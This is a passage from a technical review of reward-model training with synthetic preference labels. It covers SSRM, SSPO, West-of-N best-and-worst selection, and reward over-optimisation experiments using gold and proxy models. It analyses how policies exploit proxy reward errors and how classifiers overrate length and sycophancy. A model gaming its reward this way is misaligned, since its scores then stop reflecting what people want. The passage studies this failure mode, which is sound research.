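Without pseudo-labels, Llama3-8B needed 175,000 labelled pairs to reach 83.7%, so using SSRM was equivalent to adding about 130,000 labels, even though fewer than half of the unlabelled pairs passed the threshold in the last round.

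The confidence scores also seem to have been fairly reliable. Gemma-2B was somewhat underconfident after training on labelled pairs, and its predicted probabilities matched the true labels more closely after three rounds. But the labelled and unlabelled pairs came from the same datasets, which is the easiest case for calibration. The PrefNet experiments showed that a classifier can do badly when the outputs change.

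On Chat Hard, PairRM fell from slightly above chance to 43.0%, which suggests that self-training worsened a systematic error the threshold failed to catch. He and colleagues attribute such drops to length, because the ordinary Chat category favours longer answers and Chat Hard favours shorter ones. Gemma-2B lost its accuracy on Chat Hard earlier, during training on the labelled pairs, and three rounds of confident pseudo-labels did not restore it. He and colleagues accept that a weak first classifier can pass on its errors but say that the threshold substantially reduces the problem, which it did not do for PairRM on Chat Hard.

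The Gemma-2B classifier also labeled pairs for training another model with DPO. That model scored 2.29 out of 10 on a chatbot test judged by GPT-4, compared with 1.76 when the labels came from the classifier before self-training.

### SSPO: sorting single answers

*Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) uses a threshold to label answers rather than select the confident ones. Its method, SSPO, learns from unpaired answers, such as those in ordinary instruction-following data. The model being trained scores each answer by its average log-probability per token. Answers that score above a threshold δ become winners and the rest become losers, so none are discarded.

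To set δ, the program estimates how the scores of winners and losers are distributed in the labelled pairs, then picks the value that puts the fewest answers on the wrong side. If both distributions were normal with the same standard deviation, and their means were two standard deviations apart, even the best δ would misplace 16% of the answers.

For an unpaired answer with score r, the loss is −log σ(r − δ) for a winner and −log σ(δ − r) for a loser. This is the Bradley-Terry loss for a comparison with a hypothetical answer whose score is δ. Training starts with only the labelled pairs and gradually gives more weight to the unpaired answers. In the smallest chatbot experiment, with 611 labelled pairs and 20,786 unpaired answers, the weight on the labelled loss could fall as low as 3%.

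Lee and colleagues support the method with a theorem about the n labelled pairs. It assumes that the scores of winners and losers have means μ_w and μ_l, with μ_w higher, and that extreme scores are about as rare as under bell curves of width s_w and s_l. If

n · [exp(−t₁²/2s_l²) + exp(−t₂²/2s_w²)] ≤ α

then with probability at least 1 − α, the threshold δ = μ_l + t₁ = μ_w − t₂ lies above every losing score and below every winning score. The proof bounds the chance that any one score strays too far from its mean, then adds up these chances over all the pairs.

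The condition is very hard to meet. With 611 pairs, both widths equal to 1 and α = 0.05, t₁ and t₂ must each be about 4.5, so the two means must be about nine standard deviations apart. Lee and colleagues present the theorem as a conceptual foundation for a model that already separates the answers well, and show that the two distributions overlap heavily early in training.

The guarantee also covers only the labelled pairs, whose winners are already known. Extending it to unpaired answers requires assuming that their scores follow the same distributions. A single δ for every prompt works only if scores are comparable across prompts. Comparisons within a prompt can't ensure this, because they fix only the differences between scores.

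In SSPO's main result, the language model Mistral-7B, trained with 1% of the labels in the UltraFeedback dataset, beat rival methods that used 10%. Its length-adjusted win rate was 26.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which GPT-4-Turbo compares answers. The best rival scored 18.2% with 1% of the labels and 19.1% with 10%. But with Llama3-8B and 1% of the labels, SSPO did no better than SSRM, at about 15%. UltraFeedback's labels come from AI feedback, so models supplied both the training preferences and the test comparisons.

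Most of SSPO's advantage on Mistral-7B probably came from the extra answers rather than the pseudo-labels. Lee and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with DPO on the labelled pairs while teaching it to imitate all the unpaired answers, without sorting them into winners and losers. This scored 26.5% with 1% of the labels and 29.5% with 10%, while SSPO scored 26.7% and 30.0%.

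## West-of-N: labelling only the best and worst of many responses

A confidence threshold can only discard pairs, so it depends on clear comparisons turning up by chance. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) created them deliberately. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses and a preference classifier picked the best and the worst. A reward model then trained on these pairs. The name merges "best-of-N" and "worst-of-N".

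### The algorithm

1. A teacher that reads two responses side by side learns from human comparisons.
2. The policy, here the language model that the finished reward model will help to train, writes N responses to an unlabelled prompt.
3. The teacher judges a knockout tournament among the responses to find the best and the worst.
4. The program adds this pair to the training data, with the best response as the winner, and discards the rest.
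5. A student reward model trains on human and synthetic pairs in equal proportions.

The tournament saves a lot of computation. With 64 responses, the first round takes 32 comparisons. Winners are then compared with winners and losers with losers until one of each is left, which takes another 31 comparisons on each side. The total is 94, while comparing every pair would take 2,016. The result is approximate, because one wrong comparison can eliminate the best response, and circular preferences make the outcome depend on how the responses are paired.

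Only the teacher reads two responses at once. The student scores each response separately, because reinforcement learning needs a reward for a single output.

Pace and colleagues used three datasets. One has 64,000 human-judged pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and another has 170,000 pairs of chatbot answers judged for helpfulness or harmlessness. The third is UltraFeedback, whose 64,000 prompts come with ratings from GPT-4 instead of people.

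The teacher was trained on half of the comparisons, and the unlabelled prompts came from the other half, so that West-of-N could be compared with a reward model trained on all the original labels. On held-out human pairs, the teacher picked the preferred response 72.5% of the time for summaries, 66.9% for helpfulness and 71.4% for harmlessness. The figure for summaries is close to the rate at which two human raters agree (73–77%).

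### Results on summaries

The table compares four reward models for summaries, all trained on the same half of the human comparisons. The first column gives accuracy on held-out human pairs, and the second on the pairs where the human raters were most confident. For the last column, each reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, and a separate rating model compared that summary with an ordinary one from the same policy.

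| Added to the human pairs | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy on clear pairs (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.9 | 78.0 | 85.2 |
| Two random responses | 70.2 | 76.6 | 85.0 |
| Best and a random response | 69.5 | 76.1 | 87.0 |
| Best and worst response | 72.5 | 79.7 | 90.4 |

The second row shows ordinary self-training, in which the classifier labels whatever pair it gets. This method lowered accuracy slightly and left the win rate about the same. West-of-N raised the win rate by 5.2 percentage points, which is too much to attribute to chance with 1,000 test prompts.

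The accuracy gain is less impressive than it looks, because the student may only have caught up with a better-designed teacher. The student reached 72.5%, exactly the teacher's accuracy, compared with 70.9% for a baseline model that, unlike the teacher, scores responses one at a time. Consistent with this, Pace and colleagues found smaller gains when the teacher also scored responses one at a time.

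West-of-N improved accuracy by up to 2.3 percentage points, compared with the roughly one point typically gained by doubling the human data. Its gains were smaller where the teacher was less accurate, as with helpfulness.

### Why labelling every pair did harm

If the teacher is as accurate on the policy's responses as on the human-labelled pairs, it mislabels more than a quarter of random pairs of summaries. These pairs make up half of the student's training data.

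Labelling only the best and worst responses can remove most of the wrong labels. Suppose the teacher scores each response, and that both true quality and the teacher's errors follow bell curves. If the teacher ranks 72.5% of random pairs correctly, its scores have a correlation of 0.65 with true quality. The top and bottom scores among 64 responses are about 4.7 standard deviations apart on average, compared with 1.1 for two random responses. With a gap that wide, the response labelled best is better than the one labelled worst more than 99% of the time.

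Pace and colleagues saw the same trend when they asked GPT-4 to check the labels. GPT-4 agreed with West-of-N labels more often as N rose, and eventually more often than it agreed with even the most confident human labels.

But label accuracy can't fully explain the results in the table. In the bell-curve example, pairing the best response with a random one gives about 88% correct labels, far more than ordinary self-training, yet the reward model trained on such pairs had the lowest accuracy of the four.

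Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, offer a possible reason. As N grows, nearly every comparison of this kind includes one of the few top responses, and two middling responses are rarely compared. A student can therefore learn to recognise excellent summaries without learning to rank average ones. This would be consistent with a higher win rate and lower accuracy, although best-and-worst pairs also leave out comparisons between middling responses and did not lower accuracy.

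### The effect of on-policy responses

Human comparisons often involve responses that the current policy would rarely write. Pace and colleagues found that their policy was orders of magnitude more likely to produce the West-of-N responses than those in the human data. They suggest this is why the synthetic pairs helped at least as much as additional human labels.

On-policy responses aren't enough without good labels, since ordinary self-training used them too and gained nothing. Two filtering experiments help separate the effects of label quality and on-policy responses. Keeping only the West-of-N pairs the teacher was most confident about improved both accuracy and the win rate. Dropping the pairs the policy was least likely to generate improved accuracy less, but it helped the reward model choose better summaries from the policy's own output.

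The separation is incomplete because raising N makes the labels more reliable but also makes the responses less typical of the policy. A direct test would be to have people label random pairs of the policy's responses.

Two rival methods show the same trade-off. RLAIF uses a general-purpose language model to label response pairs, and its labels can be wrong. RLCD generates the winner and the loser from opposite instructions, such as asking for a "coherent" summary and an "incoherent" one, so neither response is typical of the policy. When Pace and colleagues added synthetic preferences from each method to the same human data, both helped less than West-of-N.

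Developers can also keep the existing labels and correct the reward model's training for the change in the policy's outputs. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports higher win rates for this approach than for retraining on synthetic labels, on both chat and summaries. The synthetic-label method was reimplemented from a published description and was not West-of-N.

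### What the theorem guarantees

Pace and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often West-of-N labels are right. Let P\*(A ≻ B) be the true probability that people prefer A to B. If the teacher's estimate of this probability is never wrong by more than ε, for any prompt and any pair, then as N grows without limit,

P\*(best ≻ worst) ≥ 1 − 2ε

Suppose ε = 0.1 and the policy can produce a pair in which everybody prefers the same response. The true probability for that pair is 1, so the teacher's estimate is at least 0.9. With enough responses, West-of-N selects the pair with the teacher's highest estimate, which must also be at least 0.9. That estimate could be 0.1 too high, so the true probability for the selected pair is at least 0.8, and up to one label in five could still be wrong.

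The 1 in the formula requires a pair in which people always pick the same winner. If they agree only 85% of the time on even the clearest pair, the bound falls to 0.85 − 0.2 = 0.65. At 70% it is 0.5, no better than guessing. Agreement could easily be this low for short summaries of the same post, which may all be acceptable. A Bradley-Terry model with finite scores also never gives a probability of exactly 1.

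Requiring the same error bound for every pair is an even stronger assumption. A teacher could be within 0.02 of the truth on nearly all pairs and wrong by 0.5 on one pair in a million. Its ε would then be 0.5, and the theorem would guarantee nothing. Such a rare pair still matters, because sampling an unlimited number of responses will eventually produce it, and West-of-N will select it if the teacher overrates it enough.

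The first step of the proof gives a more useful statement that holds for any N and doesn't require a certain winner. If the teacher gives the selected pair a probability of 0.99 and is wrong by at most 0.1 on that pair, the true probability is at least 0.89. But the error on the selected pair is hard to know, because selection tends to favour pairs with large errors.

### Selecting the teacher's largest mistakes

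A response can come top of 64 because it is good or because the teacher overrates it, and usually both are true. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for it when the spread of measured results follows a bell curve. On average, the candidate with the best measurement overstates its true advantage by

(1 − h²) · σ · κ

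where σ is the standard deviation of the measurements, κ is how many standard deviations above average the top candidate usually lies, and h² is the share of the variance that reflects real differences. For the summary teacher in the bell-curve example, h² is 0.65², or 0.42. So 58% of the apparent lead of the top response is error. That share is the same for every N, but the error itself grows with N because κ does.

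Random errors do little harm here, because the label is still almost always right. But a systematic error can pass to the student even when the labels are correct. Suppose all of the teacher's error comes from overrating formal wording, which is unrelated to quality. More than 99% of the West-of-N labels are still correct, but the winner is also the more formal response in more than 99% of pairs. A student could therefore fit the synthetic data almost perfectly by scoring formality alone. Training on the human pairs would discourage this, because formality would not predict their winners. Checking a sample of the synthetic labels wouldn't reveal the problem, since nearly all of them are right.

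Pace and colleagues expected that results might eventually get worse as N grew, because selecting from more responses could exploit the teacher's errors (over-optimisation). They saw no decline in the student's performance or in GPT-4's agreement with the labels up to N = 64.

That doesn't rule out a decline at larger N. *Whether or Where?* (2026) analyses scores that are usually reasonable but occasionally wildly wrong, and proves that the rare errors can have little effect until N is large. If true quality spans a range of 1 and one response in 10,000 gets a wildly wrong score, these errors can't change the average quality of the selected response by more than 0.01 until N exceeds 100. But in the worst case analysed, the selected response ends up no better on average than a random one as N keeps growing, and a test that stops at N = 64 would miss this decline.

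### Models as judges

The win rates in the table come from the Autorater, a smaller preference classifier that Pace and colleagues trained on the human comparisons held back for testing. They used it to avoid judging the outputs with the reward models they were training. On the datasets' training sets, which it had not seen, the Autorater agreed with human choices for 71.3% of summary pairs, 64.5% of helpfulness pairs and 70.0% of harmlessness pairs.

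The Autorater and the reward models were trained on different pairs from the same datasets. If both exaggerated the same habit of the human raters, choosing the best of 64 responses would favour that shared error and raise the win rate. The 90.4% win rate may therefore overstate how often people would prefer the selected summary.

No people judged the final outputs, but GPT-4 provides a more independent check. It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and reached similar conclusions. In direct comparisons, it also preferred a summarisation policy trained with West-of-N to one trained with all the human data and to one trained with RLAIF. Pace and colleagues noticed that RLAIF scored unusually well with GPT-4 and acknowledged that one language model might favour preferences supplied by another. For this reason, they had used a different model, PaLM 2, to create the RLAIF labels.

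### Repeating the process

Reinforcement learning changes the responses the policy writes, so the reward model's training pairs are out of date again. Pace and colleagues therefore repeated West-of-N on the summaries, sampling from the updated policy and using the previous round's reward model as the teacher. In every round, half of the training data was human pairs.

With repetition, the accuracy gain on human pairs shrank, but the quality of the best-of-64 summaries rose further. According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), accuracy on a fixed benchmark can mislead when the policy's outputs differ from the benchmark's, which is a reason to give more weight to summary quality. But falling accuracy could also be an early sign that the reward model is drifting away from human preferences, and the only evidence against this comes from other models' judgements.

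*GRAM-R²* (2025), which also trains a reward model on its own labels over several rounds, describes the spread of labelling errors from round to round as a main difficulty and limits it with a confidence threshold. *PerSPL* restarts the reward model from random weights before each round. Its gains over the best rival on Reddit summaries were small, at 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points. Human checks between rounds, like those of Liu and colleagues, cost more but can catch an error that every earlier model shared.

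### Later tests of best-and-worst selection

Best-and-worst selection has since become a common way to make training pairs for DPO, where the student is the generator. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) includes baselines that use the highest- and lowest-scoring of four responses. *BEACON* (2025) compares its sampling method with one that uses the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16.

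More responses don't always help in this setting. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) raised the number of responses per prompt from 5 to 200 and found that performance fluctuated or fell. With 400 responses, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-adjusted win rate of 42.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with the 48.2% an earlier study had reported with five.

The problem seems to lie mainly with the rejected response. Xiao and colleagues trained models on 21 combinations of high and low scores, and usually got the best results when the rejected response scored about two standard deviations below the average, rather than when it had the lowest score. Choosing the highest-scoring response as the winner did no comparable harm. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses also gave the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting.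 The model may learn little from rejecting a terrible response because it is so easy to recognise.

In practice, they take the best of all the responses and the worst of a random five, which raised the 42.0% to 49.1%. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for the point two standard deviations below average. If the scores followed a bell curve, the worst of five would on average be only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so the method probably doesn't depend on matching that point exactly.

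Pukdee and colleagues tested best-and-worst selection for training reward models, treating labels from a Skywork reward model as the truth. This method worked better than pairing the best response with a random one when training pairs were scarce, and about as well when they were plentiful. In their tests on chatbot answers, 2,048 best-and-worst pairs, each chosen from 16 responses, gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs of random responses, although the random pairs needed half as many responses in total.

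They recommend a small N when labels are easy to get, as a classifier's are. But this advice assumes that every label is correct, so it doesn't count against West-of-N, where a fallible teacher needs a large N to make its labels reliable. Two-response pairs worked well when the labels were correct by definition, which also supports the view that wrong labels caused the harm in ordinary self-training.

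Their theory also implies that a student trained on extremes will exaggerate differences. Suppose the best and worst responses come from separate batches of N, and F(A) is the share of the policy's responses that are worse than A. When each individual response is rare, the score gap that minimises the Bradley-Terry loss is

r(A) − r(B) = (N − 1) · [log(F(A)/(1 − F(A))) − log(F(B)/(1 − F(B)))]

For a response better than 90% of the others and one better than half of them, the bracket is 2.2. With N = 2, the student would give the better response a 90% chance of winning. With N = 64, the gap would be 138 and the student would be practically certain that the better response would win, even if people preferred it only 60% of the time. A real network would learn a much smaller gap, especially if it also trained on human pairs. The ranking is still correct, but the probabilities would make poor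 soft labels and would make a confidence threshold useless in a later round.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested best-and-worst selection on responses from 30 language models, so on-policy sampling can't explain their results. A language model judged all 30 responses to each prompt. The untrained model scored 0.290 on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models. Training on the best and worst responses added 0.318 to that score, while training on random pairs added 0.278. With DPO, the average gain over four tests was 0.111 for best-and-worst pairs and 0.046 for random pairs. But the best-and-worst average includes a loss of 0.016 on following instructions, where random pairs gained 0.028.

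They did slightly better on both measures with a method called DeltaUCB, which needs a judgement on only two responses per prompt. A group of reward models estimates each response's score and its uncertainty, and the program selects the two responses with the largest plausible gap in score. A separate judge then picks the better one. If the reward models have overrated a response, the judge can give the pair the opposite label, whereas West-of-N uses one teacher to both select and label the pair. The judge in these experiments was another language model, so any mistakes the judge shared with the reward models would still have reached the student.

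## Reward-model labels in place of human ones: the over-optimisation experiments

Over-optimisation occurs when a policy's reward-model scores keep rising after people have stopped seeing any improvement in its outputs. Pace and colleagues looked for it with up to 64 responses per prompt and found none, but other models judged the results. Measuring it with people would take many judgements at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by replacing the people with a large reward model, which they called the gold model because its scores count as the truth.

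The experiment has four steps:

1. The gold model scores pairs of responses, and the higher score in each pair decides the label.
2. A smaller reward model, the proxy, trains on those labels.
3. The researchers optimise a policy against the proxy.
4. Both models score the resulting responses.

In synthetic labelling terms, the gold model is the teacher and the proxy is the student. Because the gold score is correct by definition and takes only computing time to obtain, the researchers can measure the proxy's error exactly at any point.

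Gao and colleagues took their 6-billion-parameter gold model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. Their proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, a tenth of which they kept for testing. They optimised the policy by best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning.

### Labels that were too certain

Suppose the gold model scores response A 0.4 above response B, so A should win about 60% of comparisons. The hard label records only that A won. A proxy that fits such labels well will predict a near-certain winner for pairs that the gold model scores almost equally, so it will be miscalibrated even if its rankings are right.

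Gao and colleagues tried drawing each label at random from the gold model's probabilities, so that a response with a 60% chance of being preferred would win only 60% of the time. This gave noisier results, so they kept the hard labels and corrected each proxy afterwards by multiplying all its scores by one constant. They chose the constant that brought the proxy's probabilities closest to the gold model's on held-out pairs. If a proxy typically scored two responses 2.0 apart where the gold model scored them 0.4 apart, the constant would be about 0.2.

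The correction was meant to make scores from different models comparable. It can't change which response scores highest, so it has no effect on best-of-N sampling, and Gao and colleagues expected it to have almost no effect on reinforcement learning. They also shifted every model's scores so that the starting policy's average score was zero.

A developer who trains a student model on a classifier's hard labels could make the same correction, but only if the classifier's probabilities are calibrated. Otherwise the student would learn the classifier's miscalibration.

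### The rise and fall of the gold score

As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the average gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted one formula for each method:

Best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the average gold score, which starts at zero. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, so it measures how much optimisation has changed the responses. The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation counteracts that rise. Both coefficients depend on the method and the proxy.

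For best-of-N sampling, the KL divergence depends only on N and equals log N − (N − 1)/N. The table shows one curve with illustrative coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| N | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), which is 2 here and corresponds to 147 responses per prompt. Most of the gain comes from the first ten responses, and going from 147 to 60,000 loses a third of the peak gain. The gold score would return to zero at d = 4, but that would take about 24 million responses per prompt.

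Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results only up to N = 1,000, then tested it up to N = 60,000. It predicted the new gold scores well, which is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to data they had already seen. The reinforcement-learning formula, however, implies an infinitely steep rise in gold score at the start of optimisation, and Gao and colleagues don't expect it to hold near that point.

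Reinforcement learning also changes the policy much more for the same gain, so its gold score peaks at a larger KL divergence. A developer therefore can't apply a safe KL value from one method to the other. The two methods look more alike at the same proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

### Why the gold score falls

Random error alone wouldn't produce this curve. In the earlier bell-curve example of the winner's curse, the errors were independent, and the same share of the top response's apparent lead was real for every N. Errors of this kind make the proxy exaggerate the gain, but they don't make the gold score fall.

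Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the proxy trained on. A feature that correlated with quality in the training pairs may stop doing so in more extreme responses, just as the driving classifier kept rewarding speed beyond the range people had labelled. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, which fits this explanation if they learn rules that hold for a wider range of responses.

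A larger policy did not make over-optimisation worse. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better responses than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes.

Their formula also gives an estimate of how much fresh labels could raise the gold score. If developers split a reinforcement-learning run into k equal stages and train a new proxy on the current policy's responses before each one, the final gold score rises by βd log k. With β = 0.1 and d = 5, four stages would add about 0.7. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up. They tested neither assumption. Fresh labels also leave α unchanged, so they don't recover the gold score lost to random error in the proxy.

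### How many comparisons the proxy needs

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.693. Averaged over proxy sizes, the loss was 0.686 after training on 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 after 8,000. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons gave 0.684, so repeating data helped much less than adding new comparisons. Beyond 2,000 comparisons, more data improved every proxy, but Gao and colleagues found no formula for the effect of data size as clean as the ones for proxy size.

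Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They treat optimisation as choosing the best of many responses whose gold scores follow a bell curve. The best of m random draws from a bell curve lies roughly √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average, so each further gain takes many more draws. A set of M comparisons contains at most 2M different responses, and the labels carry no information about any others. From this they prove that the gain in gold score can't exceed

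σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores, K is the largest KL divergence allowed, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With σ = 1 and p = 0.01, and with K large enough not to matter, raising M from 600 to 300,000 lifts the limit from 2.3 to 4.2. Five hundred times as much data doesn't even double it.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The gold model labelled up to 300,000 pairs, 300 for each of 1,000 prompts. They then used each proxy to pick the best of N responses to each of 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score at any N.

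Across ten versions of the smallest proxy, trained on between M = 600 and M = 300,000 comparisons, the curve a + b√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A curve in √M explained 80.3%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. The results rule out the two faster kinds of growth.

They are much less decisive between √(log M) and log M, which explained 99.0%, because the two curves are similar over this range. Doubling the data from 150,000 to 300,000 adds about three-quarters as much as doubling it from 600 to 1,200 under √(log M), and the same amount under log M. The square-root form did significantly better for the two larger proxies with error-free labels. When Aouad and colleagues drew the labels at random from the gold model's probabilities, which changed 33.6% of them, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better (95.4% against 95.1%).

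The larger training sets also covered more prompts. Every prompt contributed 300 pairs, so the smallest set covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The improvement may come largely from the variety of prompts, in which case labelling more responses to the same prompts would help less.

### Where the old and new laws differ

Both studies describe a gold score that at first grows with the square root of the KL divergence. This holds in the best-of-N formula when d is small, because the formula is then close to αd, and in the new law while K is the smaller of the two terms.

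After that, the earlier curve turns down, while the new expression levels off. They differ because Aouad and colleagues calculate the best gain the data could support. Their theory uses an ideal proxy that gives each response its expected gold score given all the comparisons. Optimising against such a proxy can't lower the gold score on average. A trained network has no such guarantee, so a developer still needs something like Gao's β to estimate how much over-optimisation lowers the gold score.

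The new law suggests stopping at a KL divergence of about log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is what Aouad and colleagues describe as a stylised measure of how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the stopping point is 8.0, which corresponds to best-of-N with about 8,100 responses. If p is 0.001, it falls to 5.7, or about 800 responses. A developer cannot measure p directly, so the practical advice for now is that the safe amount of optimisation grows slowly with the amount of data.

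The new law has no threshold at 2,000 comparisons. That may not be a real disagreement, because the fitted curve can start anywhere, including at a gain of almost zero for 600 comparisons. The newer proxies also started from much stronger language models.

The starting model can matter as much as the amount of data. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained proxies on labels from the averaged scores of two gold models with 8 billion parameters each. A proxy built on Qwen3-1.7B agreed with the gold labels on 79.5% of held-out pairs after training on 3,000 pairs. One built on Llama-3.2-1B needed 20,000 pairs to reach 79.7%.

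The experiments also measured the share of the proxy's gain that wasn't matched by a rise in the gold score. When each proxy chose the best of 64 responses, this share was 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 pairs, 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000. Synthetic labels are cheap, so adding more is an easy way to reduce it, although this brings the proxy closer only to the gold models.

### Attempts to prevent the fall

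In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated the experiment with openly available models. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and their proxies had 7 million to 1.3 billion. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels, because human raters disagree about that often and Gao's labels contained no noise.

"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" trained five proxy reward models on the same labels with different random seeds. It tested two ways of combining their scores into a reward: taking the lowest score, or taking the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the proxies. With proxies of 44 million parameters, both methods kept the gold score from falling in best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 responses. The final gold score was about 30% higher than with a single proxy when the labels were clean and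 about 75% higher when they were noisy. Averaging alone still led to over-optimisation with noisy labels.

For reinforcement learning, Coste and colleagues also needed a small KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. With a single proxy, they needed a penalty twenty times as large to prevent the fall, and the policy ended up noticeably worse.

An ensemble helps only where its members disagree. If the gold model's labels contain a systematic error, all five proxies can learn it, and then even their lowest score will be too high. Taking the lowest score doesn't reliably correct the proxies' own errors either. When Wang and colleagues used the lower of two scores from proxies built on different language models, outside judges preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting policy's in 61.4% of comparisons, compared with 66.6% when they used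 a single proxy.

The KL penalty seems to make the gold score level off instead of falling. In Wang's reinforcement-learning runs, which used a small penalty, the gold score levelled off and then dropped by at most 0.1 standard deviations, but 41–66% of the final proxy gain was false. Gao and colleagues used no penalty in most of their runs. When they added one, the gold score followed the same curve but stopped sooner, as if they had ended training early. The two results are compatible if Wang's policies stopped near the top of the curve.

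Another option is to check some of the responses during training. Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy's reward with the gold score for a random share of responses, and subtracted a penalty if the proxy had overrated the response by too much. They set the penalty in inverse proportion to the share checked. Checking 20% of responses raised the win rate from 66.6% to 71.4%, while checking 2% with a penalty ten times as large raised it only to 67.2%. Each run produced about 307,000 responses, so checking 20% meant scoring roughly 61,000 of them, which is easy with a gold model but would be a large project with people.

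### The error that the gold model hides

A proxy model trained on a gold model's synthetic preferences can go wrong because the gold model differs from people or because the proxy differs from the gold model. These experiments measure only the second error. Suppose optimisation raises the proxy score by 2.0, the gold score by 1.2 and people's satisfaction, on the same scale, by 0.7. The measured shortfall is 0.8, but the real one is 1.3. The two errors can also offset each other. If the proxy fails to learn one of the gold model's mistakes, the experiment counts this as an error, even though people would agree with the proxy.

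One of Gao's test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Given 10 responses, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Given 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34, which the experiment correctly counts as over-optimisation. Given 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes. Its gold score of 0.55 was the highest of the three, but most people would surely prefer the sponge. A single question can't show how common such mistakes are, but each one raises the average gold score and so counts as an improvement.

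Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. They add that human labels have a similar problem, because raters may choose a response that only appears to do what they want. The experiment depends most on the gold model's scores for the extreme responses that heavy optimisation produces, but the model may be least reliable on these because people never compared them.

*AlpacaFarm* (2023) offers a rare comparison between GPT-4 and human raters. The researchers trained policies on human labels and had people judge the results, then repeated this with GPT-4 in both roles. As optimisation continued, the win rate rose and then fell with people but didn't fall with GPT-4, so a developer relying on GPT-4 would have optimised for much too long. Testing individual labels would not have revealed the problem, because GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human raters 65% of the time,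 about as often as another person did (66%).

The researchers suspected that GPT-4's labels were too consistent. When they used 13 different simulated raters and flipped a quarter of the labels, the fall reappeared. Noise makes the proxy worse, which could explain the change. But noise can't be the only cause of over-optimisation, since Gao's noise-free labels also produced a fall.

Wang and colleagues checked their gold models against three other language models, which agreed with the gold labels on 85–87% of pairs but may share the gold models' biases. Human checks of the final policy are relatively affordable. In *AlpacaFarm*, having people judge one model's answers to 805 instructions cost $242. At that price, checking ten points along an optimisation curve would cost about $2,400 and would show where further optimisation starts to make the answers worse in people's judgement, not just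 by the gold score.

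## Length, flattery and other biases that pass from classifier to trained model

To find where a gold model's scores differ from human preferences, people have to judge the same pairs as the model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compares human and model judgments in this way for five features of chatbot answers that models may overrate: length, structure (lists instead of prose), technical jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many general claims instead of a few specific ones).

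### Changing one feature at a time

A long answer often contains more information than a short one, so a classifier that picks it may be responding to the length or to the information. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore made counterfactual pairs, in which the two answers differ mainly in one feature. For length, they had GPT-4o answer a question and then rewrite its answer to be longer, with instructions to change nothing else. Rewriting can also alter other things, such as how smoothly the text reads, so they had GPT-4o shorten the long version again and compared the two rewrites instead of comparing the long one with the original.

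Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority decided. The vagueness pairs needed specialist knowledge, so three of the researchers judged those themselves. Four reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, scored the same pairs, and three general-purpose language models also acted as judges. Bharadwaj and colleagues used two measures:

- Skew is the share of pairs in which the model picks the version with more of the feature.
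- Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model's pick differs from the human majority's.

In this section, miscalibration means that the model's picks differ from people's, whereas the earlier sections used calibration to describe probabilities. A model can have the same skew as people and still be badly miscalibrated. For example, if both pick the flattering answer in half of the pairs, but never in the same pairs, they disagree on every pair.

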